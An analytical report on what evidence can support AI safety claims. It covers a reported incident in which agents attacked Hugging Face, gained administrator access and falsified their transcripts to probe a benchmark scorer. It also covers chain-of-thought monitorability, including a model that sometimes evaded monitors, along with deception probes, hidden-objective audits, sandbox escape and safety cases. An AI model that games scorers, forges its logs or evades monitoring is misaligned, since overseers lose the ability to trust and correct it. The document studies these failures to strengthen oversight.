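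The records were still not complete and accurate traces. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

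Some agents found a way to falsify their transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes an example in a short summary with the same title. The transcript shows a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the output is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained false outputs of this kind. All those the investigators found were obvious small tests, though a more skilful forgery would have been harder to detect. A log is therefore much better evidence if the system it describes cannot write to it. Relatedly, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating logging as a critical function, because investigators need it after a failure.

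Other findings depend on classification as well as on records. For example, the estimate that about 60 per cent of messages at the height of the attack concerned Hugging Face required a judgement about the subject of each message. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators checked samples by hand but expect that some errors remain. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's reconstruction, which METR did not verify.

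METR also infers the agents' motives. It concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Its evidence is the agents' messages and reasoning, in which many wrote that their tasks were impossible and that they wanted to make the scorer accept a false solution. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. The records can establish that an agent wrote these words before it joined the attack. Whether the words give its reason for joining depends on how closely a model's written reasoning matches the process that produces its actions.

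## Evidence about why a model produced an output

The records of the Hugging Face attack show what the agents did and wrote, but not why. Whether an assessor needs to know why depends on the claim they want to make. If two systems give the same output for every input, how they work may seem irrelevant.

### Whether process matters once behaviour is settled

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so Block imagines programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After each later remark, it does the same with the strings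 that begin with everything typed so far.

Nobody could build this machine, because if the person types 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would have to be prepared for 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. But Block's argument requires only that the number of sequences be finite.

The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant but aren't evidence of his own ability. Block allows that Martians with mental processes quite different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, do not count as intelligent.

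Safety differs from intelligence in this respect. Suppose the refund agent were a table of this kind and an assessor could search all of it. If no entry contained a payment over 100 pounds, the agent would keep to the limit, and so would a neural network or a clerk with the same outputs. Once we know every output for every input, learning about the process can't change our view of which outputs might cause harm.

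But an assessor never has the whole table, only some test results, and knowing the process can help them extrapolate to other inputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. A program that looks up products in this table and a program that multiplies would pass the same 144 tests. An assessor who has read the code knows that only the second will return 156 for 13 × 12.

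It is harder to tell which kind of program a language model resembles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) starts from the sceptical view that these models mostly repeat stored patterns, like Block's machine, and concludes that rejecting this view depends on studying how the models learn and what happens inside them. Similarly, Santos-Grueiro argues that when two policies pass the same tests, an evaluator needs information beyond inputs and outputs to tell them apart. In these cases, the assessor wants intensional evidence to support an extensional claim.

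Other claims are about the process itself, such as the claim that a lending system does not use the applicant's ethnicity or that a model is honest. Even the full table would not settle these. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that no refund is due when one is. The customer would read the same words whether the agent had misapplied the rules or had lied after correctly working out that the refund was due.

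Researchers who study lying need a definition they can apply in experiments. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses examples from the dataset Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition is extensional because it depends only on what the model answers under different instructions. It is a reasonable substitute for the intensional claim, since a model that usually gives the right answer probably has the information needed to answer correctly. But the definition would also count Block's machine as a liar if the programmers had stored wrong answers for anyone who asked it to deceive them.

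### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A person or another model can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to pay a customer twice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its system for monitoring this reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the system had been running.

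A model's written reasoning is text that the network produces, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring this reasoning to work. The model must write its reasoning down and need to do so for complex tasks. People must be able to read the reasoning, and it must match the computation that took place. The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour from the text, and the text must reveal something that the model's actions do not.

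Reasoning is called *faithful* if it matches the computation. To test this, researchers plant a cause and check whether the model reports it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint saying that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

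*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such tests on several families of reasoning models. A keyword search found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Someone who saw only the answers would therefore miss most of the hint's influence. However, the rates depend on how researchers recognise an acknowledgement. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful, while another automatic method gave 82.6 per cent. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that tested sycophancy. The paper also finds that models in every family are less faithful about hints that apply social pressure than about hints that invite rule-breaking. Sycophancy hints apply social pressure, so this finding may depend on the choice of method.

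*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves something out. If the professor's opinion made a model consider an option, and the arguments it wrote did lead it to choose that option, its account is incomplete but not false. For some purposes, though, an incomplete account is as bad as a false one. If an explanation omits the influence of an applicant's ethnicity, a regulator won't accept it just because the rest is true. A model can also make the opposite error and mention a hint that had no effect.

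*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitors can miss what influenced a model even on tasks it cannot do without written reasoning, where the important steps would be expected to appear in the text. The reasons are still unclear. The experiments covered only harmless behaviours, in models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the scoring method would give a perfect score to a model that named every possible factor as an influence.

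### OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The questions included whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had used to solve a mathematical problem, and whether its code cheated. OpenAI compared the monitor's answers with the correct ones and varied what the monitor could see.

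| What the monitor sees | Average score for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer reasoning |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline occurred because Astra more often wrote little or no reasoning before it acted, which left the monitor with less evidence. When OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, the gap largely closed on several tasks but not all. On one set of health questions, a planted change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers to these questions still cited the planted material more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so this information had not disappeared altogether.

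OpenAI also measured how well models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep evidence out of it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

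Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. If a model doesn't need to write down a plan, the lack of a plan in its written reasoning is weaker evidence that it had none.

OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. This is compatible with the decline in monitorability, because a model can violate fewer restrictions and still be harder to monitor.

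The cause of the increased control is unknown. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning through grading, and thinks that changes to the model's architecture did not cause it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways monitorability can decline in general. Developers may train a model against a monitor, accidentally include its reasoning in what they grade, or reward the wrong behaviour. The model may also do more of its reasoning internally.

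Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own newest models. None of the three companies publishes a measure for all five conditions, but for each condition at least one of them has published a measure.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a problem than of the absence of one. If the refund agent writes that it will pay a customer twice and then does so, an assessor has good evidence that the second payment was not an accident. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it supports a much weaker conclusion.

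### Probes on internal activations

An assessor with access to a model's internals does not have to rely on its written account. As a network processes text, it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each token at each layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The most common kind calculates the score

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

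where the *x*s are the activations, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples. The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on pairs of examples. The model's reply is the same in both examples of a pair, a simple statement about something like the size of blue whales, but the standing instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. Training finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would respond to the effect of the instruction and not to whether the statement turned out to be true.

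They tested these probes on ten separate datasets of replies that Gemma 2 9B had written itself. They also tried dozens of other instruction pairs, some describing a particular type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing.

| Probe | Average AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen using a few samples kept separate from the tests | 0.721 |
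| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

On one dataset, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, so it tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than dishonest ones. The last row shows what might be possible if an assessor knew in advance which type of deception to expect, but assessors often won't know this.

Probes did far better when Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested them on different parts of the same dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies within a dataset, although some of that information may reflect incidental differences, such as topic or style. It is harder to find a probe that also works on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

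A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it was set to give them on 1 per cent. Even at the 1 per cent rate, a company whose agents take 100,000 neutral turns a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day.

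This probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by another model, Gemini. The result shows that GLM's activations can help classify suspicious transcripts, but it does not show what was happening inside Gemini when it wrote them.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favourable results for probes, which it tested on agents carrying out sabotage. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either a separate language model monitoring the agent or the agent itself when asked about its own behaviour. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than the separate monitor. The probes performed much worse on the smallest models, but they kept improving as the researchers added training examples, up to about 153,000. Results from probes trained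 on a few hundred simple facts may therefore understate what the method can do.

What a probe's result is evidence of also depends on what the probe has learned to detect. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) responded to instructions to deceive, even when the model's output happened to be correct. They could therefore show that a model had been instructed to deceive, but not whether it had deceived anyone. Probes trained only on neutrally worded text failed after small changes of style, though training on four additional styles helped them handle styles they had not been trained on.

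The lower a probe's detection rate, the less reassurance an assessor can take from the absence of an alarm. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 replies are deceptive, and a probe flags 57 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the honest ones. It then passes 43 deceptive replies and 882 honest ones, so about 4.6 per cent of the replies it passes are deceptive, compared with 10 per cent overall. If the agent deceives in a way that the probe does not recognise, the probe may flag only 2 per cent of the deceptive replies, the same rate as for honest ones. The absence of an alarm then provides no evidence, and the probability that a reply is deceptive remains 10 per cent.

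A probe-based alarm also has limits, because a probe detects correlations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network. If a customer types their postcode into a refund request, a probe may well recover it from the agent's activations. This would show that the postcode is available inside the model, but not that it affects the payment.

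### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether some activations affect an output by changing them. In *activation patching*, they run a model on two inputs, such as two refund requests that differ only in the postcode. They then repeat the first run but replace some of its activations with those from the second. If the payment changes, the replaced activations influenced it.

Intervening in a model's run supports a causal claim for the same reason that a controlled experiment does. Researchers can repeat the run with the same weights, input and seed, keeping everything the same until they make their change. If the arithmetic is reproducible, any difference in the output must come from that change. A probe cannot provide this evidence because it only observes the run.

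A tiny network shows the difference. Suppose it calculates two internal numbers, *u* from the price of an item and *v* from the customer's postcode, and pays

*u* + 0 × *v*.

A probe can recover the postcode from *v* perfectly even when replacing *v* never changes the payment. In that case, the network computes *v* from the postcode but does not use *v* to determine the payment.

When a network has backups, an intervention that leaves the output unchanged is weaker evidence that the replaced activation didn't matter. Suppose two activations, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are both computed from the postcode, and the output is the larger of the two. If both are 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1. A researcher who replaced them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, but replacing both changes the output to 0. A large network has far too many combinations of activations to test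 them all.

Interventions can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence about ordinary use. Even a well-chosen intervention shows only what caused an output on the inputs researchers tested. To claim that the postcode never affects payments, an assessor would still need a proof or an argument that the tested inputs represent the rest.

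### Searching for a hidden objective

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one in every test produces the same results as a model without one.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective hidden in a language model. The researchers trained the model to do what it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's replies during training. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

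Seth and Sankarapu cite this as evidence that interpretability tools help auditors uncover hidden objectives. It shows that an audit can succeed, but the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we cannot tell how much looking inside the model helped them. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate how often such audits would succeed. The researchers chose and implanted the objective, and one that emerged during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

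Seth and Sankarapu also cite other researchers who argue that audits with access to a model's internals are becoming practical for hidden objectives and open sabotage. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think interpretability is necessary for the most serious claims but not yet mature enough to verify them.

A successful audit gives an assessor a hypothesis to test. If a team suspects that a model tries to please reward models, the team can write prompts on which this objective would lead to unusual replies. If the model gives those replies, they are ordinary behavioural evidence that anyone with access to the model can check. If an audit finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the auditors may have missed something. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some implanted behaviours are provably hard to find, even with full access to the weights.

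### When several explanations fit one network

More than one detailed explanation may pass every intervention test. For example, suppose a network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Its hidden layer only stores *a* and *b*, and its last step compares them.

One explanation is that the network compares *a* with a stored *b*. To test this, we can replace the stored *b* with its value from another run. The network then compares *a* with the new *b*, as it should if the explanation is correct.

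A rival explanation is that the hidden layer has already worked out the answer, *v*, and the last step only outputs it. To test this, we need to find *v* in the hidden layer and change it. We can describe the layer by *a* and *v* instead of *a* and *b*, where *v* is 1 if *a* and *b* differ and 0 otherwise. Changing *v* while keeping *a* fixed then means changing *b*. For example, if the layer stores 1 and 0, then *v* is 1. Setting *v* to 0 changes the stored values to 1 and 1, and the network outputs 0, as the rival explanation predicts. The prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs.

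Both explanations pass all their tests, although they locate the comparison in different places. The second passes because our method of finding *v* does the comparison itself.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found this kind of ambiguity when they searched exhaustively for explanations of small networks trained on simple logical functions. Different parts of the same network could account for its behaviour, and different algorithms could match the same part. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any method, however complicated, to translate between activations and the algorithm's steps. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect match with language models that had random weights and could not perform the task.

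One reply is to allow only simple translations. If we can detect *v* only by checking whether some weighted sum *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* is above zero, the rival explanation fails. The sum would have to be above zero when exactly one input is 1, so *w*₁ + *c* > 0 and *w*₂ + *c* > 0. It would have to be at most zero when the inputs match, so *c* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0, while adding the last two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. This restriction is useful only if networks store information in such a simple form, an idea that Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses.

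Méloux and colleagues suggest another reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Many claims also don't require a unique explanation. Under both accounts of the small network, its output depends on *a* and *b*, so an assessor who wanted to know only that could accept either. If researchers use a wrong explanation to shorten a proof, the resulting guarantee may be weaker, but it still holds.

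The ambiguity is more serious when an assessor uses an explanation to predict what a model will do on new inputs. The assessor can check the explanation only on inputs they have tried, and another explanation may fit those equally well but predict different behavior on new ones, as with the two multiplication programs.

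## What an assessor can sign

Someone deciding whether to use an AI system usually needs a conclusion that no single proof, test or log can support. In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers argue for such conclusions in a *safety case*. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, so it has to withstand challenges from people who doubt it.

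A safety case concerns one system. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) contrasts it with a developer's safety framework, which sets general policies for all the developer's systems. If something goes wrong after release, the people responding can return to the safety case and check whether the safeguards it relied on are still sufficient.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is the one that matters to the person making the decision. The argument divides it into smaller claims, and may divide those again, until each of the lowest claims rests directly on evidence such as a proof, a measurement or an inspection.

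For a shop that receives 50 refund requests a day, the top claim might be that the agent will wrongly pay out no more than 2,000 pounds a year on average. Three smaller claims support it:

- The shop's records show that it receives about 18,250 requests a year.
- The gate prevents the agent from paying more than 100 pounds on any request.
- Tests indicate that the agent makes a wrong payment on at most one request in 1,000.

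The agent should therefore make at most 18.25 wrong payments a year on average. Each is at most 100 pounds, so the expected loss is at most 1,825 pounds a year. This conclusion needs both the limit from the proof and the error rate from the tests. Without the error rate, the shop could not rule out a wrong payment of 100 pounds on every request, which would lose it 1.8 million pounds a year, and without the limit, it could not rule out a single mistake that emptied the account.

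The argument is weakest where it extends the test results to the coming year, when fraudsters may send messages unlike those in the tests. It therefore needs another claim, perhaps that the shop checks a sample of payments every day and can switch the agent off.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks. For the gate, an assessor must show that its specification is strict enough to keep the shop within its limit, that its code meets the specification, and that any code the specification did not call for does no harm. For example, if the gate uses a payment library that can also send payments in batches, the assessor must show that no order from the agent can trigger a batch.

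### A proved limit on payments

The assessor could sign the following certificate for the limit:

> The refund system whose gate has this hash pays at most 100 pounds in total on any one request number, whatever the customer message, sampling seed or model weights.

This follows from the earlier argument that every payment passes through the gate and that the gate refuses any order that would exceed the limit. That argument assumes that only the gate holds the credentials for the payment account, that it handles one order at a time and adds amounts exactly, and that all amounts are in pounds. The certificate mentions request numbers because "one request" is ambiguous. If the agent could issue new numbers, it could split a payment of 500 pounds into five requests without violating the certificate.

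The shop can replace the language model without voiding the certificate, because the proof does not depend on any assumptions about the model. Changing even one line of the gate's code voids it, because the hash no longer matches and the proof may no longer hold. Giving a second program access to the payment account also voids it.

The proof does not support the claim that the agent can't overpay a customer, though the shop might prefer to announce it. A customer who is owed 20 pounds could still receive 100, and a customer with two request numbers could receive 200.

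### A measured error rate

The certificate for wrong payments has to describe the tests:

> We randomly selected 3,000 of the requests customers sent in August and ran version 4.2 of the agent once on each. Our reviewers found no wrong payments. For requests from the same mix, this version's error rate is below 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The figure comes from the 3/*n* bound, which assumes that the runs are independent and that the reviewers recognise every wrong payment. The assessor can check the reviewers by adding known wrong payments to the ones they review. If the reviewers catch only nine in ten, the bound rises to about 0.11 per cent.

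"The same mix" excludes people who are trying to make the agent fail. Amer and colleagues recommend similar wording for rules that no filter can enforce exactly. Such a rule should state a tolerated error rate, the expected pattern of use and the kind of attacker it allows for, rather than promise that a system never produces a certain kind of output. They also ask people who propose AI systems to distinguish between proven guarantees, measured reliability and results they only expect.

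Changing the model's weights or standing instructions creates a different program, which the certificate does not cover. A shop that rents its model from a provider therefore needs to know whether the provider can update the model without notice. A change in the customers' requests also voids the certificate, even if the agent stays the same.

The certificate's limit of 0.1 per cent applies to the average error rate over all requests, so an assessor can't use it to tell each customer that the chance of a mistake on their refund is below 0.1 per cent. If one request in a hundred is in Welsh, the sample contains about 30 of them, and 30 runs without a mistake show only that the error rate for Welsh requests is below about 10 per cent.

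### A verified record of one payment

Suppose a customer disputes a payment, and the assessor examines the gate's log:

> At 10.32 on 14 September 2026, the gate received an order to pay 80 pounds on request 5117. It had recorded no earlier payment on that request. It found that the total was within the limit of 100 pounds and approved the order. The bank made the payment at 10.33.

The assessor has to assume that the agent could not write to the log and that the gate was running the approved code. An outsider should also have held a copy of the log's latest hash since before the dispute began. The bank's own records independently support the last sentence.

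Later changes to the system, such as retraining the model or raising the limit, can't void this certificate, because the gate will still have approved that payment. The certificate would be void if the agent had found a way to falsify the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts in July.

The log may also contain the model's written explanation that it was paying because the parcel arrived broken. The assessor can certify that the model wrote this, but not that the broken parcel was the reason for the payment. The certificate covers only one payment, so it doesn't establish that the gate checks every payment.

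### A finding about the model's internals

An assessor with access to the model's activations might sign this:

> We tested the model with this hash on 500 pairs of requests that differed only in the customer's postcode. In 12 pairs, copying the postcode's activations at layer 20 from one request into the other changed the amount the model ordered.

Within each pair, only the postcode can account for a difference between the activations, so the experiment shows that information about the postcode can affect payments through this part of the model. A single pair would have been enough, provided that the arithmetic is reproducible. If the amount also changes when the assessor repeats a run, the 12 changes may be noise and the certificate is void. Retraining the model would require a new experiment.

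This certificate does not support the claim that the model ignored the postcode in the other 488 pairs. The postcode might have affected those payments through another layer, or a backup might have hidden its influence. The result also does not show that the postcode affects 2.4 per cent of refunds, unless the pairs are a random sample of real requests.

If none of the 500 amounts had changed, the assessor could have certified only that this intervention had no effect on these requests. Changing the design would better support the claim that the model never uses the postcode. If a simple program removes every postcode before the text reaches the model, the assessor can prove, without examining the model, that the program works. Customers may still mention their street or town, so removing postcodes would not rule out every use of a customer's address.

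### An inventory of 21 governance instruments

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments are asking for stronger assurances than assessors can give. They call an assurance *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim. The claim may still be true. The stronger wordings for the refund agent would all be fragile.

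To find out how common the problem is, they listed 21 governance instruments, including binding laws, voluntary standards, a vetoed bill and AI developers' own frameworks. For each one, they estimated how much access to a model someone would need to check the claims behind it, then compared this with the access independent assessors usually get under voluntary agreements. Their scale starts with access to prompts and replies, then adds documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access to its weights and training, and finally inspection by the state.

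For 16 of the instruments, they judged that assessors could check the claims only partly, or only with better access. For three others, they judged that the necessary access is not in use at scale: the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. They rated Singapore's AI Verify highest because its claims mainly concern properties that tests can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs. They left a United Nations resolution unrated.

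Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings partly reflect their own judgement of what assessors should be able to do. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The ratings also depend heavily on what they think a law implies. For example, they list behavioural tests and documents as the kinds of evidence for both SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but give SB 53 a worse rating. The inventory is useful for comparing the instruments, but the number in each category is not a measurement.

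They also match types of claim with the evidence needed to support them.

| Type of claim | Behavioural tests | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| There is no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| There is no deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The rows on hidden objectives and deception express Seth and Sankarapu's main thesis, which is right about behavioural tests, since a model may conceal an objective in all of them. But as they accept, calling internal evidence "needed" does not mean it is sufficient.

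For the top row, tests can bound a bias on a stated set of inputs or for a stated pattern of use, but not on every possible input. The table has no row for the absence of a capability, which failed attempts to elicit it cannot establish. With biological weapons, a government may most want to know whether a model lacks the capability to help.

### What two laws require

Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires a developer to certify that its model has no hidden objective. Article 55, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are procedural. The tests produce evidence about behaviour, but the article sets no maximum failure rate and requires no evidence about a model's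 internals.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe publicly how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that has made 200 unsuccessful attempts to get its model to design a weapon is therefore legally safer reporting those attempts than announcing that the model can't design one.

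Seth and Sankarapu connect these procedures to hidden objectives by asking what a developer would have to know about a model for its report to be meaningful. A regulator should ask this too. But this concerns what would make the law effective, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the question remains open.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a requirement about internals. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article does not specify how accurate the interpretation must be or how anyone should check it. It is also unclear whether interpreting an output requires knowing how the system produced it. A bank clerk might correctly interpret a credit score by knowing how often people with that score fail to repay, without knowing how the network calculated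 it.

Developers have responded to these laws with descriptions of their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from models it has released and, in some cases, from models used internally that might evade oversight. OpenAI (2026) introduced the framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. An assessor with the right records could certify that OpenAI followed these procedures for a particular model. The certificate would not establish that the model is safe, since a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still miss a risk.

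### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to prepare structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades it receives. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover a model's use inside or outside the company.

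Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. They would require a developer to support several kinds of claims.

| What the developer would have to support | What the claim is about | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the training team wrote a dissenting report, and the team replied | The developer's procedures | The report and the reply |
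| Each senior reviewer can veto the run | The developer's procedures | Company rules and past decisions |
| Training does not reward cheating | How the developer trained the model | Checks of the training tasks and graders |
| The model cannot get out of its sandbox | The system's behaviour on every input | The sandbox's design and attempts to break it |
| The monitor catches known kinds of misbehaviour | A measured detection rate | Examples planted for the monitor to find |
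| Nobody can alter the agents' records | The design of the storage | Inspection of the storage and its permissions |

None of these is a direct claim that the model has good objectives. The procedural claims are the easiest to certify but the furthest from what the public wants to know. A dissenting report may be excellent or perfunctory, so its existence is weak evidence either way.

Like the claim about the refund agent's gate, the claim about the sandbox would hold whatever the model tried to do, but it is much harder to prove. The gate is a few lines of code with one route to the bank, while a training sandbox includes operating systems, networks and shared services such as the one the agents misused in July. OpenAI relies partly on having its strongest models try to break out. If they failed, that would be evidence from testing, but it would be little evidence of whether the sandbox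 could contain a more capable successor.

The guidelines also cover events that would void a safety case. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the affected run pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the developer must have a plan ready to pause all the affected runs. These rules are valuable because a certificate with conditions is of little use unless somebody checks that the conditions still hold.

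### Four claims about subversion

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would examine its models and safeguards as embedded assessors. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
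- Strong tests and attacks by experts do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use concerns finished runs, so complete and accurate records could settle much of it. Apollo would still have to decide which actions count as attempts at subversion. A model that deletes a log may be hiding something or tidying up, depending on how it arrived at the action.

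The claim about training also concerns the past, but assessors can't check it from the records alone. They can find out which attempts the graders rewarded, but whether those rewards gave the model an incentive for subversion depends on what it learned from them, and two models could learn different things from the same rewards.

Apollo can sign the claim about the tests once it has run them, as long as it describes what they were. That claim would not support the stronger statement that the models will not subvert their safeguards in use, since a model may recognise the tests and behave differently during them.

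The claim that reasoning would be detectable is the hardest to certify. It covers future occasions, and it depends on how closely the reasoning a monitor can detect matches the process behind the model's actions. It also affects the other claims, because if a model can work against its developer without leaving detectable reasoning, finding no suspicious reasoning in its tests and records is much less reassuring.

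Apollo's access also affects what it can sign. According to Mowshowitz, a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, which will list the questions the team could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

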